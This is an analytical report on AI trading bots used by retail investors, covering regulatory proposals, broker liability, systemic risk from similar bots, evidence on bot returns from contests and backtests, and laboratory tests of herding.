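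Peirce (2023) objected that the proposal reflected a loss of faith in disclosure and in the ability of informed investors "to think for themselves". Gensler replied that December that existing rules already barred brokers and advisers from dealing with such conflicts "through disclosure alone" (quoted in Jim Hamilton's blog, 2023).

Uyeda was right about the breadth, but better drafting could have fixed it. Peirce's objection is more fundamental, and it seems weaker for bots than for the apps of 2023. A warning helps an investor if she remembers it when she decides to trade. An owner who has delegated her trading may have read the warning months earlier, and she isn't there when the bot decides.

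On 12 June 2025, under new leadership, the SEC withdrew this proposal and 13 others. To revive it, the SEC would need a new proposal and a new round of public comment, according to Swan and Appelman (2025), in *SEC Withdraws 14 Pending Rule Proposals*. Carlton Fields, a law firm, links the withdrawals to the regulatory freeze that President Trump ordered on his first day back in office.

Reviving the 2023 text would solve only part of the problem. It dealt with conflicts of interest, so it would not have addressed errors that involve no such conflict, such as a model misreading an earnings report. It also applied to brokers and advisers, and most AI developers are neither. It would almost certainly have covered a broker's in-app bot, but it might well not have covered an outside bot.

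### What a broker can supervise

Brokers reasonably object that they can't supervise a model they neither built nor can see. With an outside bot, the broker sees only requests for data and orders to trade, and the developer may change the model without telling the broker. Mondaq's *FINRA Highlights Supervisory Risks and Use Cases for Agentic AI* reports that the hard-to-follow decisions FINRA has warned about also make it harder for a firm to supervise its own bots.

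Strict liability, which makes a firm pay even if it did nothing wrong, could also end the service for small investors. Robinhood earned about $30 per funded customer from transactions last quarter, a rate of $120 a year. A 10% fall in the average bot account would cost its owner almost $170. A broker that had to refund every such loss would probably bar bots from small accounts or charge high fees for them. Customers would also have reason to gamble, since they would keep the gains and the broker would cover the losses.

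This reply is a good argument against a promise to refund all losses, which the lawmakers' letter doesn't ask for, but a much weaker one against a duty to install sensible checks. A broker doesn't need to understand a model to reject an order 50 times larger than any the customer has placed before, or to stop a bot that has traded 200 times in one morning. Most of the safeguards in question 5 don't require that understanding either. The broker builds each one only once, so the cost per account is low and need not price out small investors.

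Liability for breaking the owner's instructions is harder to design. If a bot exceeds a hard limit, the broker's software has failed and the broker should pay. But the part of the mandate written in everyday language, such as an instruction to trim "my portfolio", can have several reasonable meanings. A broker that paid whenever an owner disliked her bot's interpretation would face constant disputes.

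The law could also require the broker to compensate the owner first, and let it recover the money from the AI developer if the model was at fault. The owner of a small account would then not have to sue an AI company, and the broker is far better placed to negotiate terms with one. This could work for in-app bots, since the broker chooses which models customers can use. For outside bots, the broker would need a contract with each developer, and it would probably turn away customers whose models came from developers that refused to sign. Owners would have fewer models to choose from, so more owners would use the same ones.

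## The case that many similar bots endanger the market

When a bot loses its owner's money, the owner and the firms can dispute who should pay. But if thousands of bots sell the same shares within an hour, the price also falls for people outside that dispute, including savers whose pension funds hold the shares. Economists call this an externality, a cost that a decision imposes on people who had no say in it. Each bot adds so little to the fall that neither its owner nor its broker has much reason to prevent it. Central banks and other financial authorities have repeatedly warned of this danger this year, though nearly always as a possibility.

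### What the officials fear

In *Agents of change*, a speech on 30 June 2026, Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said AI agents could amplify volatility in markets already under stress if they "respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers". Regulators should therefore ask whether the financial system as a whole can observe and contain what the agents do, as well as whether each firm uses its models properly.

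According to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026), the Bank's November assessment found that the trouble could arise even if every system did what it was meant to do. Suppose 10,000 owners each tell a bot to sell a share once it has lost 10%, a fairly prudent instruction. An inspector who tested any one bot would find nothing wrong, but all 10,000 would sell into the same falling market.

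This limits what rules for individual firms can achieve. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, has drawn up 12 practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter reports that they cover areas such as management oversight, testing and incident handling. A bank could follow all of these practices well and still own the same shares as its rivals.

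Fauvrelle and Rohár (2025), two economists at the European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, apply the argument to ordinary investors in *Preparing for systemic risks in the age of generative artificial intelligence*. They describe "vibe trading", in which someone tells an AI system in everyday language what she wants and lets it carry out a strategy she hasn't examined closely. Because the models learn from similar data, many owners could end up with much the same strategy without knowing it. Fauvrelle and Rohár say the result could resemble the GameStop episode but happen much faster. Bots remove the delay that comes from small investors making decisions and placing orders by hand.

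Speed matters because investors who sell early in a panic lose less than those who sell later. The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann, who have written about AI and financial crises since 2024, argue that AI systems may decide within minutes to sell, when people would have taken days. A crisis could then be quicker and more severe.

Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned in *Artificial intelligence and Financial Stability* (2026) that fast automated trading could spread from heavily traded shares and government bonds to markets with weaker safeguards. When firms trade loans privately, for example, there may be no one who can halt trading as an exchange can for shares.

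### Four sources of similarity

Bots can end up acting together because they share a model, read the same news, have similar instructions or depend on the same supplier. These causes need different remedies.

A model that overrates companies mentioned often in its training text will overrate them for every owner who uses it. The European Central Bank (ECB) has warned that if many institutions relied on a few AI providers to choose investments, they could systematically distort supply and demand, according to Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*. There are already signs of concentration. In a survey of financial firms published on 26 October by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, the three largest model suppliers accounted for 54% of the reported relationships with model suppliers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England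 And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026). That figure counts relationships, not trades, so it's only a rough guide to how many investment decisions depend on the same model.

Bots that run on different models can still trade on the same news. If a popular data feed wrongly reports that a drug trial has failed, bots may sell the company's shares whether their models are good or poor. A greater variety of models would do little to prevent this. Checking a second source before trading would help more, unless that source had copied the first.

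Owners can also make their bots alike by giving them similar instructions. Someone might post instructions that did well last month, and 20,000 people might copy them. The danger depends on what the instructions are. Interactive Brokers' sample instruction, to trim any position above 10% of the portfolio, makes bots sell shares that have risen, which tends to slow the rise. An instruction to sell anything that has dropped 5% makes bots add to the fall. To judge the danger, regulators would need to know which kind of instruction was popular, not just how many people used bots.

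Bots that have nothing else in common can be disrupted at the same time if they depend on one supplier. If a model company's servers fail at 10 a.m., every bot that uses them stops, including those that would have bought what others were selling. An overnight update could also make bots trade when nothing has happened in the market. Suppose that an account is one-fifth cash, and that a new version of the model stops counting cash as part of "my portfolio". A position that was 9% of the total becomes just over 11%. If that exceeds the bot's limit, it sells some of the position at the opening bell, and every other bot with the same model and a similar mandate may do the same.

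Much of the official evidence published since October concerns this last problem. Lewis Silkin reports that in the UK survey, the three largest cloud and computing companies accounted for 79% of firms' relationships with such providers, and only a minority of firms had tested their plans for leaving one. The Bank of England said in November that recent outages at Microsoft and Google showed why financial institutions shouldn't rely on one provider of critical software, according to Milliken and Seers's *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*. An ECB study published that month, *Financial stability implications of AI adoption in the financial industry* (Weistroffer, 2026), found that AI can expose institutions to shared risks even when they use it for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026).

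### How a crowded trade becomes forced selling

A fall in price normally attracts buyers who think the shares have become cheap. The fall is harder to stop if some holders must sell at any price, usually because they have borrowed money.

Suppose a fund owns $100 of shares, bought with $25 of its own capital and $75 of borrowed money. Its leverage, the value of its shares divided by its capital, is four, the most that its lenders or its own rules allow. Then the share price falls by 5%.

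| Step | Shares | Debt | Own capital | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $100 | $75 | $25 | 4 |
| Price falls 5% | $95 | $75 | $20 | 4.75 |
| Fund sells $15 of shares and repays debt | $80 | $60 | $20 | 4 |
| Price falls another 2% | $78.40 | $60 | $18.40 | 4.26 |
| Fund sells $4.80 more | $73.60 | $55.20 | $18.40 | 4 |

The fund lost $5 and had to sell $15. In general, a fund that keeps its leverage at *L* has to sell *L* − 1 dollars of shares for every dollar it loses. One fund's sale may hardly move the price, but if many funds own the same shares and have similar debt, they all sell at once, and their combined sales could cause the second fall in the table. A fund with the same debt but different shares would avoid losses from that fall, at least at first.

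This spiral depends on borrowed money. A fund that had paid for all its shares with its own capital would be down to $95 and could wait.

Whether a retail bot may borrow depends on its broker and account type. US rules generally require customers to have at least $2,000 of their own money in an account before they can buy shares on credit, and let them borrow up to half the purchase price. The average bot account at Robinhood holds less than $1,700, which is below that minimum. Under the minimum standard for US brokers, an owner who did borrow half would not have to add money or sell until her shares had fallen by about a third, though many brokers require this sooner.

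Bots that don't borrow could still set off forced selling by investors that do. In July, the Bank of England found that leverage in equity markets had increased significantly, according to Regulation Tomorrow (2026). If bots push down the price of a share that heavily indebted hedge funds also own, the funds may have to sell too.

### What happened in 1987 and 2007

Investors who haven't borrowed can also commit themselves to selling. In the 1980s, many pension funds and other large investors adopted portfolio insurance, a strategy that limits losses by selling as the market falls. A fund that couldn't afford to lose more than a tenth of its money might sell a quarter of its shares after a 4% drop, and more after the next one. This can work for a single fund because other investors are there to buy. By October 1987, so many large investors were using the strategy that many sold during the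 same fall, and their sales led to further sales. On 19 October, the Dow Jones index of leading US shares lost 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall.

It is uncertain how much of this was due to portfolio insurance. The introduction to Naked Capitalism's *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Stability* (2025) calls the crash "the result of portfolio insurance", whereas Fauvrelle and Rohár think the strategy made the crash worse. Their claim is easier to defend, since share prices also plunged that month in countries where hardly anyone used it. Even so, an LLM bot instructed to sell after a loss does something very similar to portfolio insurance.

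The funds that sold together in the "quant meltdown" of August 2007 had built their computer models separately and kept them secret from one another. To investigate why they had all lost money at once, the economists Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo simulated a simple strategy of the kind such funds might have used, which bought shares that had recently lagged and bet against those that had recently risen. The strategy lost about 7% between 7 and 9 August, then made back about 6% the next day.

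Bad news about the companies would be unlikely to reverse so quickly. Khandani and Lo concluded that at least one large fund had probably sold in a hurry, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere. This moved prices against other funds with similar positions, which then reduced those positions. Funds that had borrowed several times their capital lost far more than the simulated strategy, and those that sold on 9 August missed the rebound. Khandani and Lo didn't have the funds' trading records, so their explanation is an inference, but it accounts for both the losses and the recovery.

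### Reasons to doubt the danger

One objection is that there are too few bots to do this to a large market. The $250 million in Robinhood's bot accounts is tiny even for one broker. Professional firms are also cautious. Business Quarter reports that, in the UK survey, 22% of firms that answered in full had introduced agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% expected agents to perform tasks such as executing trades. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the survey had only 105 full responses and describes those firms rather than the whole sector. The results still suggest that few firms are about to let LLM bots trade freely.

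The officials mostly agree with this. Breeden said that trading firms mainly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, an outside member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By last month he was warning that AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ready supply of buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). This warning is compatible with his earlier statement because it was about what could happen rather than current conditions.

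A small total can still matter in a small company's shares. If Robinhood's bots put 2% of their money into one company, they would hold $5 million of its shares. If only $2 million of the company's shares trade each day, the bots couldn't all sell within a day without a sharp fall in the price.

Another reply is that people crowd into the same trades without bots. In July, the hedge fund Situational Awareness had to sell most of its publicly traded shares to a rival, Citadel, at a steep discount. The fund had borrowed to bet on AI companies, whose shares then dropped (Buchwald, *Situational Awareness, the hedge fund making headlines, explained*, CNN, 2026). It had held $45 billion at its peak, and some of the shares recovered right after the sale (*Aschenbrenner's AI thesis could be correct, his timing and leverage were not*, The Decoder). The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter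 (*Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*, Hedgeweek, 2026). The bet was popular. The ECB found that investment funds and hedge funds have substantial exposure to AI shares, and cited the recent collapse of a US hedge fund as a warning (*ECB fears AI bubble and draws comparison with dotcom crash*, TechCentral.ie).

Government bonds provide a clearer example of crowding. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, describes indebted hedge funds that follow similar strategies in several countries. When some of them cut their debts this autumn, they helped push up the interest rate on French government bonds, though the effect on other markets was limited.

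These cases show that other investors have crowded into the same trades before, but they don't show that bots are harmless. The risk depends on whether bots crowd more than the people they replace. Laboratory experiments, such as those in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), suggest that bots may herd less. But herding less would do little to protect the market if the bots made the same mistakes independently.

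Professional firms also differ in their data and aims. A pension fund that invests for 30 years rarely has the same reason to sell as a market maker that holds a share for 30 seconds. But in August 2007, different firms with secret models ended up in much the same trades. Bots may differ too. In ECB simulations, language models behaved in varied and unpredictable ways, while simpler programs that learned by trial and error coordinated closely and were prone to something like bank runs. Retail bots probably have less variety to protect them than professional firms do, since many of their owners choose from the same few models, buy the same data feeds and hope for quick gains.

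The disagreement is therefore partly about when to act. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank is already running simulations to find out what makes AI agents herd, and that it rejects a parliamentary committee's charge that it has taken a "wait-and-see" approach. The Bank also wants safeguards to grow as firms give agents more authority. A cheap first step would be to require brokers to record which model produced each bot's orders. Regulators could then see how much trading depended on one model while the amounts were still small.

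## Do bots invest well, and is their owners' trust well placed?

The arguments about freedom and liability depend partly on how well bots invest. A bot invests well if it earns more than a cheap index fund with the same risk, after all costs. No large broker appears to have published the returns of its customers' bots. The evidence comes instead from owners' stories, tests on past prices, public contests and one long academic test. Most of it concerns models that are at least a year old.

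### What owners report

Dean Ahrens, the 19-year-old whose bot follows big options trades, said he had turned $3,000 into $8,000 in a few months, according to the Hindustan Times report. One trade, in two options contracts on the chip maker Micron, returned over 500%. If those contracts cost $900, that trade made at least $4,500 of his $5,000 profit.

Owners whose bots do well are also more likely to talk about them. Suppose 150,000 owners, roughly the number with bot accounts at Robinhood, each make three even-odds bets that either double their money or lose it all. About 18,750 would end up with eight times their money by luck alone.

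Colin Edsman's bots have beaten most of the accounts he runs himself, but they may have taken more risk, and an index fund might have beaten both. One of the bots writes the weekly performance report, so he should check the report against his broker's statements.

### Why tests on past prices flatter a bot

A backtest runs a strategy on past prices to see what it would have earned. Backtests of LLM bots suffer from look-ahead bias. Business Standard's *AI bots auditioning for Wall Street trading are mostly losing money* gives the example of asking a model in 2026 how it would have traded in March 2020. The model's training data already includes what happened that month.

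Suppose a researcher shows a model the news from 2 March 2020 and asks whether to buy shares in a videoconferencing company. She has removed everything dated later from the prompt, but the model's training text includes years of articles about how lockdowns made such companies boom. The model answers "buy", the shares rise, and it appears to have predicted the rise. A vague association between the company and success is enough to produce this answer, even if the model hasn't memorised the share price.

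To keep a model's training data from contaminating a backtest, researchers can hide names and dates, but the model may still identify the company from its products. They can also test it only on events after its training ended, but for a new model that leaves a few months of data, and any longer backtest is contaminated.

Other flaws affect backtests of any strategy. Survivorship bias comes from testing only companies that still exist, which leaves out those that went bankrupt. Data snooping means trying many strategies on the same prices and reporting the best. Of the 80 trading systems that Xia and colleagues examined most closely, 32 had no reported control for survivorship bias and 33 had no explicit trading costs.

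Short backtests are also fragile. Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) found this in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* when they tested FinMem, a system that gives a language model a memory of past market events. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares over six months in 2022 and 2023, when holding the shares lost 20%. Li and colleagues reran the test with two OpenAI models and got gains of 20% and 5%. The developers had also reported a 23% gain on Microsoft shares, but another paper's test, which ran two months longer, produced a 22% loss. Different models or settings may explain some of these gaps, but an owner would face the same uncertainty.

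### Contests with real money

In a live contest, a model can't have read about the outcome because it hasn't happened yet. The best-known contest is Alpha Arena, run by the US start-up Nof1. In its first season, which began on 18 October 2025, six models each traded $10,000 for 17 days with no human intervention. They traded perpetual futures, contracts that track the price of a cryptocurrency and let the trader hold a position much larger than the account. Nof1 gave all six the same instructions and numerical market data, but no news.

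Only two of the six AI models in the Alpha Arena trading tournament made money. The other four each lost at least 30%, according to both ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*, which gives the final balances published by Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, and Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). The two sources differ on the exact losses.

| Model | Final balance (ForkLog) | Return on that balance | Return (Sina) |
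|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22% | +22% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +5% | +5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42% | −31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −46% | −57% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −58% | −45% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −59% | −63% |

Qwen's result in the trading competition is not enough to show that it is a good trader. ForkLog's *DeepSeek Surpasses GPT-5 in Cryptocurrency Trading Competition* reports that DeepSeek had $22,031 after nine days. DeepSeek lost more than half of that by the end.

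Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes a trade by Claude that shows why the balances swung so much. On 19 October, with about $10,260 in its account, Claude bought Bitcoin contracts worth $67,000, so each 1% move in Bitcoin changed the account by about 6.5%. Within 16 hours Bitcoin had risen by 2.8%, and the position closed automatically with a gain of about $1,840 before fees. Just before the position closed, Claude was up 23%, slightly more than Qwen's winning return, but it finished with one of the large losses in the table.

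Leverage speeds up gains and losses, and Nof1 argues that it therefore speeds up learning, but it doesn't help an observer distinguish skill from luck. Suppose a trader's Sharpe ratio, her extra return relative to volatility, is *S* over one year. Over *T* years, her expected gain grows in proportion to *T* and the typical effect of luck grows only with √*T*, so the ratio between them is *S*√*T*. Trading with ten times the money multiplies both by ten, so the ratio stays the same.

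An annual Sharpe ratio of 1 would be excellent for a professional fund. Over 17 days, the ratio falls to about 0.22, so the expected gain is roughly a fifth of the typical swing from luck. A trader this skilled would make money in about 59% of contests of that length, compared with 50% for someone with no skill and no costs. Her expected gain would take four years to reach twice the typical swing from luck.

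The second contest, season 1.5, was larger than the first but not much longer. From 20 November 2025, eight models spent two weeks trading tokens that tracked US technology shares and the Nasdaq index. Each model had $10,000 in each of four competitions, $320,000 in all. One competition had no special conditions, one required strict limits on losses, one showed the models how their rivals were doing, and one allowed maximum leverage.

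The models lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog reports that Grok 4.20 made money in all four contests, gaining 12% on average. So the other seven models made money in only two of their 28 attempts. Grok's best result was a 35% gain in the contest where models could see their rivals' performance. It placed 158 trades in that contest, while a Qwen model with the same instructions placed 1,418. In the first season, Qwen had won with 43 trades, against 238 for Gemini. OpenAI's entry rose from last in the first season to second in the next, although it was a newer model.

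Other contests have produced similar results. The blog Flat Circle compared 11 contests and found that at least one model made money in each, but the median model did so in only two, according to Business Standard. A large field is likely to include a profitable model by luck alone. For example, if eight models each have an independent 30% chance of making money, at least one will do so 94% of the time. The median is more informative, and it suggests that most of these models lost money to costs, bad decisions or both.

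Jim Moran, who writes Flat Circle, thinks the same bots would do better inside a leading hedge fund, which has private research and better execution. He may be right, but Robinhood customers don't have those advantages either.

Sina reports that Nof1's second full season had not begun by late November 2026. Nof1 plans a longer contest with its own model, web search and simple strategies for comparison, such as buying and holding. It then hopes to sell ordinary customers a system for building bots. In May, when Robinhood opened its platform to outside bots, ThinkAdvisor (2026) quoted Azhang as saying that handing money to a language model and leaving it to trade is "not a thing yet".

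### Two decades of share prices

Li and colleagues ran the most demanding test. They tested FinMem and a second system, FinAgent, on share prices, news and company filings from 2004 to 2024. To limit survivorship bias, they chose shares each year from companies then in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, including some that later left the stock market. They also deducted trading commissions.

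In one version of the test, they chose five shares at random each year. In another, they chose shares that had recently risen a lot. The table gives the average yearly return, with the Sharpe ratio in brackets.

| How the shares were chosen | Buy and hold | FinAgent | FinMem |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.7% (0.32) | 4.5% (0.09) | −0.1% (−0.25) |
| Recent winners | 9.9% (0.38) | 14.0% (0.10) | 3.6% (0.03) |

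FinAgent earned 14%, but its low Sharpe ratio means that this was a small return for the risk it took. Li and colleagues also estimated alpha, the return left over after allowing for how much a strategy moves with the market. FinAgent's alpha on recent winners was 6.6% a year, with a p-value of 0.35. If it had no skill, luck would produce an alpha at least that far from zero about a third of the time. None of the alphas they measured for the two systems was statistically significant.

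Both systems were too cautious in years when the market rose by at least 20%. FinAgent's Sharpe ratio in those years was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. Li and colleagues also conclude that the systems took too much risk when the market fell. That finding is weaker because they define a falling market as a drop of at least 20%, and 2008 appears to be the only such year in their data.

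The models may have seen some of these prices and news stories in training. This should have helped them, so their poor results are stronger evidence than good ones would have been. But the main tests used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and each system traded one stock at a time instead of managing a portfolio. Today's models could do better, but nobody has published a comparable test of them.

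The evidence is better for narrower tasks. *Can Large Language Models Trade?* (Lopez-Lira, 2025) describes language models as good at forecasting price movements from news headlines. Doug Clinton's firm, Intelligent Alpha, which has a fund driven by language models, tests how well models predict company earnings. ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025, and Clinton says the models tend to improve with each release. But a correct forecast makes money only if the share price doesn't already reflect it.

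Beating the index doesn't prove skill either. In the National Bureau of Economic Research working paper that found models favour companies in the news, the models' recommended portfolios averaged 41% semiconductor shares. These portfolios beat the S&P 500, but Institutional Investor reports that their returns were not abnormal after trading costs. An owner could have made a similar bet on chip makers through a cheap fund.

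### Why a shared strategy stops paying

A bot that finds a profitable strategy may not profit from it for long if other bots find it too. Suppose shares in small companies tend to rise from $100 to $102 in the week after a good earnings report, because many investors are slow to read it. The first bot to notice buys at $100 and makes $2 a share. If a thousand bots place the same order within a minute, they push the price to $101.80 before most of the orders go through. The remaining 20 cents a share may not cover trading costs.

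McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, measured this effect for 97 patterns that researchers had found in share returns. Profits were 26% lower after each study's data ended and 58% lower after publication. Data snooping could account for the first drop, but the further fall suggests that investors read the research and traded the profits away. Li and colleagues also cite pairs trading, in which an investor buys one of two similar shares after it lags and bets against the other. This was profitable over 40 years of data, but a later study using 48 years of data found that the profits had declined.

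Shared strategies are a particular problem for LLM bots because a model that suggests a strategy to one owner will probably suggest it to thousands. Alexander Izydorczyk, formerly head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, says in Business Standard that anyone who finds a strategy that works has good reason to keep it quiet, and that none of the AI trading bots he tracks has shown a lasting edge. If he is right about the secrecy, public results could understate what the best bots can do, but ordinary customers would be among the last to get one.

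Diversification doesn't wear out in the same way, because it reduces an owner's risk even if everyone else diversifies too.

### What fees take from a small account

Small accounts have a further disadvantage because some costs don't depend on account size. Suppose a bot replaces a tenth of its holdings on each of 252 trading days a year. It loses 0.05% of the value of every order to the spread, the gap between a market maker's buying and selling prices. The model costs ten cents a day, and the owner pays $10 a month for a data feed.

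| Yearly cost | $1,700 account | $50,000 account |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | $43 | $1,260 |
| Model | $25 | $25 |
| Data feed | $120 | $120 |
| Total | $188 | $1,405 |
| Share of the account | 11% | 2.8% |

If an index fund earned 7%, the smaller account's investments would have to earn about 18% to match it. Trading once a week and cancelling the data feed would cut the yearly cost to about $14. If the broker charged a commission at the 99-cent minimum per order that Li and colleagues used in their tests, two orders a day would cost $499 a year, or 29% of the smaller account.

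Language models don't reliably take these costs into account. In Nof1's early trials, the models kept taking small, quick profits that fees wiped out, so Nof1 had to change the instructions to encourage fewer, larger trades. In the long tests, the share FinMem spent on commissions was five to nine times FinAgent's. Li and colleagues didn't deduct the cost of running the models, about $700 for the main set of tests.

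### Does trust follow performance?

Psychologists have found that people can trust an algorithm too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to make forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their applications. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts, including its mistakes. Participants then chose whether to be paid according to the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often, even if they had seen it forecast more accurately than the person.

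In *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people can also favour algorithms. Their participants made estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then received advice. Everyone got the same advice, but people moved their estimates further towards it if they thought it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Professional forecasters relied on the advice less than ordinary participants did, which made their estimates less accurate.

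These results are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't watched the algorithm make mistakes. People may start out trusting an algorithm and lose that trust when they see it go wrong. That would be a problem in investing, where luck can make a good decision lose money or a bad one make money. If one bot beats the market by an average of 3 percentage points a year, another trails it by an average of 3, and luck independently moves each result by about 15 points, the worse bot will finish ahead in almost four years out of ten, so owners who judge by one year's results will often keep the wrong one.

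The participants in the 2015 experiments were wrong to give up on a model that forecast better than people. The owner of an LLM bot has no evidence that it does better than people, so giving up on it after a loss may be sensible, even if the loss was bad luck.

People can also trust a language model to invest because it is good at a different task, such as explaining finance. Niszczota and Abbas (2023), in *GPT has become financially literate*, found that GPT-4 scored 99% on a test of financial knowledge, up from 65% for an earlier version of ChatGPT, and ran a preliminary test of how people use GPT's advice on a savings problem. A model that explains compound interest perfectly may deserve trust as a teacher, but this is weak evidence that it trades well. In Nof1's trials, the confidence that models reported also seemed unrelated to how well they traded. Qwen routinely reported the highest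 confidence and GPT-5 the lowest.

None of these experiments followed people who left a bot to trade for months. Ahrens told the Hindustan Times that he is thinking about how to bring his bot into his overall portfolio. If other owners also add money after a few months of good returns, the bots that happened to take the most risk in a rising market will attract the most savings.

To justify trusting a bot's investment skill, a track record would have to cover every account that used the bot and compare each account's returns, after all costs, with those of an index fund of similar risk. It would also have to span several years, including a serious market fall, with the same model and much the same mandate. Using the same model for that long is almost impossible, because AI companies replace their models long before they could build up such a record.

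An owner can learn much sooner whether her bot follows instructions, because each order is a separate test. If a bot places 1,000 similar, independent orders without breaking its mandate, she can be 95% confident that it breaks the mandate in fewer than about three of every 1,000 orders. A broker could publish such figures for each model within weeks of its release.

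## Do bots follow one another?

A bot can keep strictly to its mandate and still buy a share mainly because other investors are buying it. Investors can lose money by herding like this, but also by ignoring what others know. Whether following others is profitable depends largely on how far the price has already moved. In laboratory tests by two Federal Reserve economists, LLM bots herded less than finance professionals, partly because the bots overlooked information in other traders' decisions.

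### When it pays to follow others

Suppose a share costs $50 and is equally likely to turn out to be worth $100 or nothing. Each investor has a private signal, such as her own reading of the company's accounts, which is right 70% of the time. Investors trade one at a time and can see earlier trades, but not the signals behind them. The first two buy. The third has a bad signal, which on its own would be a reason to sell.

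The two purchases suggest that the first two investors had good signals. A good signal is 70% likely if the share is worth $100 and 30% likely if it is worthless, so each one multiplies the odds that the share is valuable by 7/3. Two good signals take the odds from 1:1 to 49:9. The third investor's bad signal multiplies them by 3/7, which leaves 7:3, or a 70% chance that the share is worth $100. If the price is still $50, she should buy.

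The fourth investor can work out that the third would have bought whatever her signal was, so he learns nothing from her purchase. He is in the same position as she was, so he buys too, as does everyone after him. Economists call this an information cascade. The first two signals are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time, and if they conflict, the process in effect starts again. About 16% of cascades therefore lead to the wrong decision. A thousand investors may misjudge a share because the first two received wrong signals, even though each investor decided sensibly.

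This changes if the price responds to trades. A market maker who sees two purchases can do the same calculation and raise the price to about $84. The third investor still values the share at $70, so she sells. With a good signal, she would have valued it at $93 and bought. Once the price reflects the information in earlier trades, an investor's own signal is her only reason to trade, so she gains nothing by copying others.

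*Multidimensional Uncertainty and Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Avery and Zemsky, 1998) showed that herding can be profitable again if traders know something that the market maker doesn't. Suppose a drug company has just finished a trial. Investors who follow the company know this and have formed views about the result. The market maker doesn't know there is news and assumes that most buyers are investing their savings, so it raises the price only slightly after each purchase.

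The table shows the third investor's position in each case. The last row assumes that the market maker sees a 15% chance of news, and that 5% of traders have no information even when there is some.

| How the price responds | Price after two purchases | Her estimate with a bad signal | Her best decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't | $50 | $70 | Buy |
| Fully | $84 | $70 | Sell |
| Slowly | $58 | $69 | Buy |

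When the price responds slowly, herding is temporary. The market maker keeps raising the price as investors keep buying, until an investor with a bad signal is better off selling.

### Bots in place of London professionals

Cipriani and Guarino (2009) tested this theory in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* on 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London. Groups of eight traded an asset worth either 100 or 0 lire, a made-up currency that the experimenters converted into pounds at the end. A white signal meant the asset was probably worth 100 lire, and a blue one meant it was probably worthless. Each signal was right 70% of the time.

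Before each trade, all the participants said what they would do if they got a white signal or a blue one. A computer then picked one of them, revealed that person's signal and carried out the matching decision. This let Cipriani and Guarino see directly whether private information made a difference, because someone who would buy on either signal was ignoring it. Each group traded both with prices that adjusted fully, so that herding was never profitable, and with prices that adjusted slowly, so that it sometimes was.

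Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. Each model took the role of all 32 participants, and Hansen and Lee averaged the results across the models. The models received instructions that closely followed those given to the professionals, along with the current price, the earlier trades, and the participant's past decisions and reasons. The table gives the results from the 2026 version of their paper.

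| Decision | People, full adjustment | Bots, full adjustment | People, slow adjustment | Bots, slow adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy on white, sell on blue | 45.7% | 61.0% | 50.9% | 97.4% |
| Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | 19.6% | 29.5% | 20.1% | 2.6% |
| Herd: trade with the majority on either signal | 4.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 0% |
| Contrarian: trade against the majority on either signal | 8.9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 0% |
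| Same trade on either signal, with no majority | 5.2% | 0% | 3.4% | 0% |
| Don't trade on either signal | 12.3% | 0.1% | 16.5% | 0% |
| Buy on blue, sell on white | 3.4% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |

The bots never herded, but the professionals rarely did either, and the professionals' herding figures are estimates. Cipriani and Guarino's published results don't fully separate herding from contrarian trading, so Hansen and Lee used simulations to estimate the share of each. The experiment is stronger evidence that bots act on their private signals than that they herd less than professionals. The professionals refused to trade on either signal in 12% to 17% of their decisions, while the bots almost never refused.

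The averages also combine models that behaved very differently when prices adjusted fully. Llama followed both signals in 98% of its decisions and Claude 3.7 in 71%, but Claude 3.5 and Nova Pro did so in only 37% and 38%, less often than the professionals. When prices adjusted slowly, all four models followed both signals at least 89% of the time.

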